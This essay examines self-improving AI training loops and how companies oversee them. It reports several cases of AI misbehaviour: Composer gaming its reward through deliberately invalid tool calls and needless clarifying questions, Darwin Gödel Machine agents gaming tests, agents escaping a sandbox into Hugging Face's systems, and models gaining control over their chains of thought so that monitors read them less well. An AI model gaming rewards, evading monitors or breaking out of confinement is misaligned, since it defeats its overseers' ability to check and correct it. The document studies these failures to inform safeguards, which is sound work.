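### Two ways Composer cheated

Cursor disclosed two cases of reward hacking, and in both Composer had learned to avoid being scored. In one case, Cursor originally threw out any example in which Composer made an invalid request to use a tool. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail, to avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

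The other case was harder to spot because the behaviour looked sensible. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is unclear, but the reward didn't discourage unnecessary questions. Staff noticed in their monitoring that the share of responses with edits was falling, and they changed the reward. Without that change, the share would have kept falling steeply. Cursor had deliberately given Tab a score of zero for doing nothing, which was useful there, but much the same rule let Composer avoid penalties by not doing the work people asked for.

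Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with, since real users complain when their work doesn't get done. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. Their argument depends on that condition, which is harder to meet when users can't judge the results. Programmers usually find out quickly when an agent hasn't done its job, so their reactions are a fairly good check. But someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit a job or confront a relative may never learn whether the advice was good.

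Fast updates also leave less time to detect a problem before the next version is released, even though they make it quicker to fix. Cursor can repair a bad reward within hours, but OpenAI needed about two days of monitoring to be sure that the GPT-4o update had gone wrong. A five-hour loop could release nine more versions in that time, each trained on reactions to the one before.

### What live use adds

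The main argument for these loops is that users know things the model doesn't. A programmer's decision to delete a suggestion, for example, can add information the model's own outputs lack. Live use also provides a steady supply of fresh outside data, which helps prevent model collapse. Jackson and colleagues say that companies can simulate a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but that the programmer is much harder to simulate. Training on real sessions avoids the errors of a simulated user.

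However, users contribute less information from outside the model than the volume of data suggests. When a user accepts a suggestion, the model wrote the code and the user only approved it. A correction or an explanation of what went wrong provides much more information than a click. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer jobs, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

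In January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told Axios that Google was also exploring whether models can "continue to learn out in the wild" after training. Cursor is looking into versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. These could be more useful to each customer, but training could also teach them to exploit the habits of a smaller group, as happened with the 2% of users in Williams and colleagues' study.

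### Consent, and training on employees

A user's agreement to training isn't enough to establish consent, because the results affect everyone who uses the next version. A person who enjoys flattery and gives it a thumbs-up helps make the model more flattering for strangers. Conversations can also contain private details about people who never agreed to anything. Users who give permission may still not know what the company is doing with their data. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't proactively announced the April update and that its release notes said too little about the changes.

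Companies also want data from their own employees, whose work shows how skilled people use computers. Meta told staff in April 2026 about a programme that recorded keystrokes and mouse movements, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta wanted to teach models routine skills such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Staff couldn't opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition to end the programme. They worried it would capture passwords and immigration documents, and some feared it would help build their replacements.

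In June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. It then suspended the programme after an engineer found that employees across the company could access the data, including private conversations. Meta says participation will be optional if the programme returns. It hasn't said whether it trained any model on the data it had collected.

SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, announced a broader plan in August. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* reports that Musk told employees the Grok models would learn from internal company data, including employees' communications, and that "in a way, it will be trained on you". Musk presented this as a way to give Grok human values. The company didn't specify which data it would use or how it would protect people's privacy.

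An acquisition can put data that people gave to one company within reach of another company's training runs. Before SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14 (Cursor, 2026), Cursor was developing an agent called Grok Bot for SpaceX, and its engineers came across a potential problem with the data. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes the inquiry that followed. The investigation alone doesn't prove that any confidential data reached SpaceX.

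Employees' sessions with agents may be more valuable training data than keystrokes, because they record an expert giving instructions, spotting mistakes and changing course. Anthropic has already used its researchers' sessions with Claude to test the model's judgment. Training on such sessions could teach a model some of the research judgment that people still supply, and employees' normal work would then help automate their own jobs.

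## Can people still check a system that keeps changing?

People can still check a changing system, but every check misses some faults, and the system often changes again before a check is finished. A stricter rule would allow a change only after a person or a machine has proved that it helps. Researchers worked out this idea in detail long before companies used language models to improve language models, and its problems help explain why people now rely on tests instead.

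### Proof before every change

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts. One part acts in the world, for example by steering a robot, and the other searches for proofs. The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, the likely behaviour of the environment, and a *utility function*, a formula that scores success. It looks for new code and a proof that switching to that code now gives a higher expected score than leaving the program alone. If it finds both, the machine switches. The new code may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

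If the machine leaves its program alone, it can still find a better change later, so the proof also shows that waiting isn't better. The machine can even replace its utility function, but only if the replacement scores better by the old one, which in theory rules out behavioural drift.

However, the guarantee depends on the quality of the axioms and the formula. Nobody can write a formula for honesty, or axioms that describe how millions of users will react to an answer. The proofs are also hard to find, though some would be easy, such as a proof that doubling the speed of a routine the machine will use for years is worth a moment's work. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must skip some real improvements. The bigger problem in practice is that it must also skip any improvement whose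 proof is too long for its time and memory.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests. The tool ought to help a coding agent, but it might confuse one whose model learned to work differently, and the only practical way to find out is to try it.

### The difficulty from Löb's theorem

A second problem appears when the successor also relies on proofs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) derives it from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *T* be a consistent set of axioms and rules that includes arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, if *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *T* already proves *P*.

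Suppose version 1 of a system acts only when *T* proves that an action is safe, and it is deciding whether to build version 2, which also uses *T* but finds proofs faster. Version 1 can't predict every proof that version 2 will find, so it needs the general principle that if *T* proves an action is safe, the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this about a particular action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. Version 1 would therefore have to find version 2's proofs in advance, which defeats the purpose of building version 2. *T* also can't prove that everything it proves is true. That would include the statement 0 = 1, and by the same theorem *T* would then prove that 0 = 1.

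A system can't in general prove the soundness of a successor that reasons the same way. It can approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then every generation must be weaker than the last. If version 1 has ten extra assumptions and each successor drops one, the chain ends with the tenth successor, which has none left to drop.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to avoid the obstacle in some purely logical settings, but the problem remained open for systems that reason with probabilities. A later paper, *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, found that with simple approaches, the system either can't justify even obviously safe changes, or reasons incorrectly and can put off an important task forever.

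When Yudkowsky announced the work, one critic replied that AI could be designed in so many ways that research on a single formal model would probably turn out to be irrelevant. Yudkowsky answered that people need to solve a simple version of the problem before they can say precisely what is missing from it. For companies that train language models, the critic seems to have been right about the proofs, since a language model's weights aren't a list of axioms and companies approve new models by testing them.

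Yudkowsky's reason for wanting proofs has held up better. If each change carries a small risk of disaster, the risks add up, whereas a change backed by a valid proof from true axioms adds none. If each update carried an independent 0.1% risk (an invented figure), a company that updated its model daily would have about a 31% chance of at least one disaster within a year. Tests that most people would accept for a single release may therefore be too weak for a self-improvement loop.

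### Tests instead of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaced proof with experiment. It began with one simple coding agent, which had a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeated the following steps 80 times:

1. Choose an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. Have that agent read the records of its own test attempts, propose an improvement and add it to its own code.
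3. Test the new agent on programming tasks.
4. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise, discard it.

The agents could rewrite their own Python code, which contained their tools, their instructions and the order of their steps. One useful change let an agent replace a single passage of a file instead of the whole file. Another had the agent make several attempts at a task and ask a model to pick the best. The agents couldn't change the weights of their language model or the rules for the archive and for choosing parents. They also ran in restricted environments with time limits.

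The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports for Python software, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. In a comparison run, the original agent, rather than its improved versions, made all the changes, and the gains levelled off early. This suggests that better agents made better changes.

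Selection can make such gains look larger than they are. If 80 equally good agents each had a 50% chance on every one of 200 tasks, the luckiest would score about 59% on average. Luck on that scale can't explain a gain of 30 points. The evolved agent also did better than the original on tests that weren't used for selection. After evolving on SWE-bench, it scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original's score. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the underlying model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%.

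The machine also sometimes gamed a test in a side experiment, more often when the agents could see the code that checked them.

Its rule for accepting changes was much looser than Schmidhuber's. A new agent could enter the archive even if it did worse than its parent. This happened twice in the best agent's line of descent, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have cut off that line. The looser rule is good for searching for ideas but poor for deciding what to release, so a company that used it would need a separate, stricter test for release.

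Later systems leave less of the process fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how promising whole lineages of agents are. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine, has since seen changes that pass benchmarks but fail in real use, loops that drift, and agents that find shortcuts around their constraints. It calls these the central engineering problem of self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping one part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest but can't be modified by it. That seems the right minimum, although it protects people only against faults that this part can detect.

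### A test result belongs to one version

If a company updates its model every day and a full safety evaluation takes two weeks, the model it has just finished testing is 14 versions behind the one in use. At Cursor's fastest pace, one release every five hours, the gap would be about 67 versions.

The result from version 20 still has some value for version 34, because the two are probably similar. But it is less useful when behavior changes abruptly, as the simulated customer-service agent's did after a single rewarded refund.

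A company can run short tests on every version and long ones at intervals, or hold each release until the long tests are done. OpenAI said in its September account of its research that it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, not only at the end. Testing during training finds some faults sooner, but each result still describes the model only as it was when tested.

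Even a current test result gives limited assurance. A model that fails once in 1,000 tries has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests in a row. Passing all 3,000 tests therefore supports the claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, but at that rate a model that handles a million jobs a day could still fail 1,000 times. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and says readers should consider the results together with findings about the model's awareness of being tested.

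### Reviewers who can't keep up

Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as its staff began to produce much more code. If a colleague could review an engineer's daily output in one hour in 2024, reviewing eight times as much code at the same speed would take the whole working day. The company also has more new ideas and tools than it can pursue. One employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. That is only one person's remark, but it suggests that the people in charge may lose track of their own project, which counts of merged code can't show.

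Reviewers who can't check every change can check a sample. Suppose agents propose 50 changes, five of them faulty, and a person has time to check ten at random. On average, the person finds one faulty change and lets four through. Sampling gives a useful estimate of how common faults are, but it misses most of them. Checking the riskiest changes first would catch more faults if people could tell which changes those were.

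In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that its automated Claude reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot service. Anthropic's engineers had missed these bugs, so catching a third would be a real improvement, but most would still have got through. The analysis includes no catch rate for faults that don't cause a visible incident, such as a small error in training code that makes the next model slightly worse, and no count of false alarms.

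The result supports adding an automated reviewer to human review, but it provides little evidence about whether one could replace human review. Suppose people catch 80% of bugs, a hypothetical figure, and Claude catches a third of the rest. Together they catch about 87%. If people then stop reading the code because Claude has already checked it, the share caught depends on how many bugs Claude finds alone, which nobody can work out from a study of the bugs that people missed.

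### Evaluators from the same family

Companies often use one model to evaluate another from the same family. With Claude as the judge, Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. OpenAI also has an AI classifier score its agents' work, but counts only tasks whose outcome the classifier can determine.

A judge's leniency alone probably can't account for a 50-point rise. But models from the same family can share blind spots, and in the worst case, as in the self-judging theorem, the check does nothing.

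If each new model also replaces the old one as judge, a rising score might reflect better work, more lenient grading or both. The company can tell these apart by having each judge score both the old and the new work, as long as people have also graded some of that work.

### Reading the chain of thought

Most tests look for faults that somebody has already imagined. Reading a model's chain of thought can reveal others, because the model may write down a bad plan before carrying it out. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended this monitoring alongside other safeguards, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring the chain of thought can work far better than monitoring only a model's actions and answers.

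The method depends on how the company trains the model. If training rewards the result and ignores the reasoning that led to it, the model has no direct incentive to make its reasoning look innocent. Pachocki says OpenAI has tried to train this way since its first reasoning models, and that it hid the models' chains of thought from users mainly to avoid pressure to make them presentable.

In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this monitoring was "progressively diminishing", for three reasons. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. The company has to supervise many of those messages, so it can no longer keep the reasoning fully separate from training. Second, models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and changing it. Third, better pretraining lets them do more without writing any reasoning down.

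OpenAI's view of how well people can monitor its models changed quickly. In March 2026, its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented the models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra could control its written reasoning in 60.9% of tests, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the trade site Forkast. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI describing a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can read Astra.

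A model that can control its written reasoning may not use that ability to deceive people. OpenAI says its worrying findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. So a better-behaved model can also be harder to check, which leaves its developer with less evidence that the good behaviour is real.

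The best evidence from outside the companies comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. On December 2, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. This supports Pachocki's general claim, but it doesn't show that each of the three reasons is correct or how much each contributes.

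The third reason has the most support. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) compiled evidence that models with lower perplexity after pretraining can consistently do more without written reasoning. draganover asks all the leading companies to publish this comparison, as OpenAI has done. Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own figures, so it isn't fully independent.

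OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) found the same link, and also found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. A self-training loop consists largely of those two things, so it may gradually weaken chain-of-thought monitoring, one of the main ways to watch the loop. OpenAI calls its two measures, ability without written reasoning and control over written reasoning, imperfect proxies, but still expects this monitoring to become harder as models become more capable.

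*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that training on a badly specified reward makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and describes a partial remedy. Such a reward could teach a model to cheat while making the cheating harder to see. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue to bad behavior. People need to monitor reasoning most in those cases, because a monitor can often catch an obviously bad action without reading the reasoning.

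The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's final output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. Monitoring improved in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. The result is encouraging, but researchers would need to repeat it on a model like Astra, whose reasoning became harder to monitor during ordinary development.

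Pachocki also thinks the problems are "not necessarily insurmountable" and hopes to combine the chain of thought with monitors that read the network's internal activity. Still, he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. If he is right, a company that can't read its models would have to slow down or accept more risk.

### Six safeguards

No single safeguard covers all the faults that a loop can produce. The table lists six that a company can already use.

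| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests kept out of training | Loss of a skill or safe habit that the tests cover | Faults nobody thought to test, or behaviour that differs outside tests |
| Comparison with frozen earlier versions | Drift too slow to notice between neighbouring versions | Faults that the earlier version already had |
| Records of where data came from | Which later models learned from a faulty one | Unlabelled model-written text, and faults with another cause |
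| Rollback to an earlier version | Nothing by itself, but it limits the harm from a fault people have found | Code, data and notes that the faulty version left behind |
| Reserved human data | Loss of rare knowledge and a drift away from human writing | Unsafe conduct, and errors on problems the data doesn't cover |
| Outside evaluators | Faults that staff overlook or have reasons to play down | Anything the company withholds or didn't record, and later versions |

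Fixed tests are the easiest to repeat, but they become less useful over time. Whenever a company uses a test to choose between two versions, it selects slightly for whatever does well on that test, even if no model trains on the questions. It therefore needs a second set that it doesn't use for everyday choices. Models can also become too capable for a test to measure. Anthropic notes that models went from low single digits on SWE-bench to nearly the highest possible score in two years, and that METR found Claude Mythos Preview to be near the upper limit of what its tasks could measure. A test that every version passes can still reveal a decline, but it can't show how much ability has improved.

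Frozen versions help with both problems. A company can run a new test on old models to see what has changed, and it can compare models that are far enough apart for a slow change to show. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and each daily update lowers that by half a percentage point. A company would need to send each version about 58,000 harmful requests to have an 80% chance of detecting one day's change at the usual 5% significance level. After 14 days the refusal rate is 83%, and the company would need to send only about 370 requests to each version to detect the change since the start. A company that compares each model only with the one before could therefore approve every small step in a large decline. OpenAI found the drop in Astra's monitorability by comparing it with earlier models.

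Data records matter most when reading the data wouldn't reveal the problem, as with the number lists in the subliminal learning experiments. If a company recorded which model wrote each list and later found a fault in one of those models, it could identify every successor trained on that model's output. It would still need to test those successors to find out whether they had picked up the fault. Text from the web is harder to trace, because much of it has no reliable label.

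A company can't roll back a faulty model until it detects the fault. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o, but the flattering version had already been in use for several days. Rollback is harder in an automated research loop, because restoring the old weights doesn't remove any training code the faulty model wrote or data it graded, and later models may already have learned from that work. The company would have to find and review everything the faulty model had worked on. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive is a useful example to follow, since it records every agent's parent and every change to its code.

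A company can use human data it has set aside to test whether a model is losing its knowledge of a dialect or a rare subject, and to retrain the model if generated data has gone wrong. But this data becomes outdated, and a collection of human proofs won't show whether a model's proof of something new is right.

An incident in July 2026 showed the limits of outside evaluation. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke out of their restricted environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days on site. According to Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), they relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and couldn't question the main model involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. If the investigators had been able to run a frozen copy of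 the model, they could have tested their explanations instead of only reading about what had happened.

OpenAI also said that the monitoring system it later used would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running at the time. So the incident is only weak evidence against reading chains of thought. It is strong evidence that companies should confirm their safeguards are switched on. Outsiders could quickly check whether they are on before an incident, without access to the model's weights.

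If a company could use only two of the six, frozen versions and a separate set of hidden tests would probably be the best choice, because they make the others more useful. Neither would help much with faults that nobody had thought to test for. The decline of chain-of-thought monitoring matters so much because monitoring was supposed to help with those faults.

### Could automated safety research keep pace?

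In the most hopeful case, the loop could improve the checks as quickly as it improves the models. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also do safety research. It could write tests, build monitors and look for faults continuously, and companies could add more agents as the work grew. Anthropic's agents have already outperformed human researchers on one alignment problem with a clear score. Pachocki adds that past progress on safety came with progress on capability. Reinforcement learning from human ratings made assistants both more useful and better behaved, and chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only when models learned to reason in writing.

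Fortune (2026) reports that many AI safety experts doubt that alignment will keep up if other abilities accelerate rapidly, and OpenAI says it "cannot assume" that it will. One reason for doubt is that loops work best where a program can score the result. An agent can measure whether a training method makes a small model refuse more harmful requests, but it can't easily measure whether the method will still work on a much more capable model in untested situations. Pachocki says there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise to new situations, and that people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. People would then have to rely on AI they can't fully check to help develop the theory they need to check it.

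People must also judge the results. If agents produce 50 safety findings a week and staff can properly assess only 10, faster agents just add to the backlog. If staff let another model assess the rest, they need a reason to trust that model. A wrong safety result can do more harm than no result, because the company may release a model because of it.

This objection is strong, but it doesn't mean people must repeat all the work. In mathematics, checking an answer is usually easier than finding one, and safety research can have some of the same advantage. Researchers can deliberately give a model a fault, keep the details from the automated investigators and see whether the investigators find it. Because the researchers created the fault, they know the right answer, and people need to check only the design of the test and the final score. Bakker and Anwar used a related approach when they tested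 their remedy on models whose reasoning they had made worse on purpose.

Planted faults may differ from those that develop by accident over many rounds of training, so a method that finds every planted fault could still miss the natural ones. People would have to judge how similar the two kinds are, because no score can determine that. This is less work than reviewing every experiment, but it requires the kind of judgment in which Anthropic says people still have an advantage over AI.

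## What could make a company slow or stop the loop?

The only documented pause in an internal loop came in July 2026, when OpenAI stopped part of its training after an accident in which agents compromised its research infrastructure. No leading company has announced that it was slowing down because its models had become too good at AI research, although several have written rules for that situation.

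Rules for product releases mostly don't cover this kind of risk. Once a new model works, staff can have it write training code, grade data and run experiments, possibly months before any customer sees it. Anthropic's figures on its coding sessions, for example, include a period when Mythos Preview was available only inside the company. If a model at that stage tampers with its successor or escapes its restricted environment, the harm happens before there is a product to test or withdraw. A company might also decide that its best research model is worth more in-house than on sale, in which case rules that take effect at release would never apply.

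### Thresholds at three companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a voluntary policy with a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | Models that could replace all its research staff, or AI progress at twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of automation | Models that have substantially sped up AI progress, or could replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost |
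| Evidence | Its own tests, and the time between model generations | Its own estimate of how fast overall ability is rising | Its own early-warning tests |
| What follows | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | More scrutiny, and a delay only in certain competitive situations | Tighter security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
| Who decides | Company leaders, with advice from a safety group and oversight by a board committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies |

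OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the bluntest rule. The threshold in the table, called Critical, applies during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. A lower threshold, called High, requires better security but no slowdown. A model reaches High when, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant.

The pace test for Critical would be met very late. OpenAI's example is a jump as large as the one from its o1 model to o3 about every four weeks, and that pace must last "several months". If that means three months, OpenAI would have built about three new generations before meeting the test. OpenAI could also work at four times its 2024 pace indefinitely without meeting it.

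A superhuman research agent might appear sooner, but OpenAI gives no criterion for recognising one. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes this objection and adds that the GPT-5.5 system card reports outside evaluations of biological and cyber risks but none of self-improvement. It argues that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed the line. That seems right, since OpenAI would have a lot to lose by deciding that one had.

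The halt also lasts only until OpenAI itself has specified the safeguards. The same rule covers cybersecurity, where Astra is the first real case. In early August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It moved work on the model to more secure environments, and many workloads stopped, but some training continued. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards, and the rollout began within days. The rule evidently changed how OpenAI worked on Astra, but it did not delay the model's release for long.

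Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a lower threshold with milder consequences. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one, which is harder than doubling researchers' output. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings 3 times more computing power and 3 times better algorithms, a combined factor of 9. A year at double the rate would have to bring a factor of 81.

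Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. It must get an outside review of its next risk report if the public version leaves out important information. It also promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a clear lead over every competitor, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Anthropic makes no such promise for when a careless rival is close behind, which may be the most likely case. It does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

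Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise because careless developers would set the pace if careful ones stopped. Under the new policy, if Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because its models add little to the risk rivals already create, it needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's financial interests.

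Google DeepMind's policy deals with internal use most directly, because its safety review covers large-scale internal deployment as well as release. However, the company's own governance bodies judge whether the review is good enough.

### How Anthropic judged itself in August 2026

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report again rated the risk from automated research as "low". According to ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic was noticeably less confident in this rating than before, and its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to tell them apart. The Risk Report also raised its risk rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

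Once those tests were exhausted, the judgment depended mostly on estimates of speed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic still put its speed-up below the threshold of two. METR's later estimate was too close to two to show whether the company had crossed it.

Anthropic had also revised the threshold on July 8, about a month before the report. The new wording makes clear that Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. For example, suppose progress runs at 10 units a year, then the contribution from everything except AI falls to 5 and AI adds another 5. Progress would be twice as fast as it would be without AI, but the threshold wouldn't be crossed because the total would still be 10.

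Anthropic argues that the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration, which a steady total doesn't suggest. That is defensible, but in this example the company would depend on AI for half its progress and would still have to oversee all that AI work. A company also invites suspicion when it changes its own test shortly before applying it, even if it has good reasons. To its credit, Anthropic published the change and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

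Outside review can make such judgments easier to challenge. METR published two reviews of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report, one of the text it first received and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. It told readers to rely on the first. Readers could therefore see what the company had written before anyone outside criticised it.

### The pause at OpenAI

On July 20, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff reviewed each type of work separately before restarting it. On August 18, the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold while staff gathered evidence from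 smaller runs.

Research as a whole continued, including some reinforcement learning on Astra-class models. Between July 20 and August 6, most of that reinforcement learning, measured by processor use, was meant to test safety and security improvements.

The restrictions that followed on August 7 applied only to Astra. Over the next week, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2%, while the number assigned to other model classes rose by 17.2%. OpenAI calculated that this increase offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the processors in the analysed workloads, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

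A limit on a company's most capable model can leave its research effort almost unchanged, because processors are too expensive to leave idle and researchers always have other experiments waiting. If those experiments produce a better training method on a smaller model, the company may later apply it to the larger one. The limit could therefore delay a particular model without slowing the loop much.

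The data cover one week at one company, and OpenAI imposed the restriction for security, not to reduce its total computing. The result shows that a cap has to cover more than the newest model, but not that a cap on all such computing would fail. OpenAI similarly concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should also consider how companies use the computing power that new controls free up. One option is to require that some of it go to safety research. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first.

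The pause also left OpenAI with a smaller, more automatic way to stop activity. Its new monitoring system checks models' internal activity for signs of trouble and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts several teams, which are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This default makes it harder for staff to let a run continue when they are unsure about it. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. It also relies partly on models' written reasoning, which is becoming a less dependable guide to what they do.

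OpenAI paused because of an incident, not because of its threshold for self-improvement. Outside experts also questioned whether the company was applying its cybersecurity threshold properly. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if the July incident didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

### What the law requires

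Existing laws mainly require companies to describe and report the risks of internal use. None of the three discussed here requires a company to stop when its models reach a certain level of research ability.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers companies' internal use of their own models. It applies most fully to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks and report serious safety incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. OpenAI reports that the heaviest tenth of its agent users each use more than $7,000 of AI a day at customer prices, so one of them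 would use $1 million worth in under five months.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It broadly follows California's approach but gives companies 72 hours to report incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to assess severe risks, including loss of control, throughout a model's life and not just at release. But the Act covers models placed on the EU market, and its introductory text suggests that a model used purely for internal processes may fall outside it. It is therefore uncertain whether the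 Act covers a research model that a company never sells.

In May, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices fit the California law and the EU code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for loss of control and a procedure for reporting critical incidents to outsiders. OpenAI says its internal practices go beyond what the law currently requires, which means it could legally drop some of them.

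### Tracking the loop in public

The least demanding proposal is to make companies publish how far they have automated their own research. OpenAI supports a legal requirement for companies to publicly track progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has proposed shared measurements. It also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. These evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and check the published figures.

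Anthropic and OpenAI have both used Epoch AI's classification of research work, which is a start toward a common scale. But Anthropic used it to rate how independently Claude carries out each kind of task, while OpenAI used it to sort the text its agents produce, so a regulator couldn't compare the results directly.

Tracking wouldn't slow companies down directly, but any later limit would have to be based on something measurable. Once a limit depends on the figures, companies will have a reason to keep them low. A company that wanted to avoid reporting "fully autonomous" research could have a person approve each project with a click, which would lower the rating without changing anything important. Outside evaluators would have to examine what the person did.

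### A verifiable joint pause

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed "Pacing the Frontier", petitioning the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem the petition is meant to solve: industry leaders increasingly think a slowdown may be necessary, but no company believes it can slow down alone.

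Pachocki writes that OpenAI focuses on recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He also writes that greatly accelerating AI research may not be the right choice for researchers collectively. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until governments, auditors or international bodies can enforce shared safety standards.

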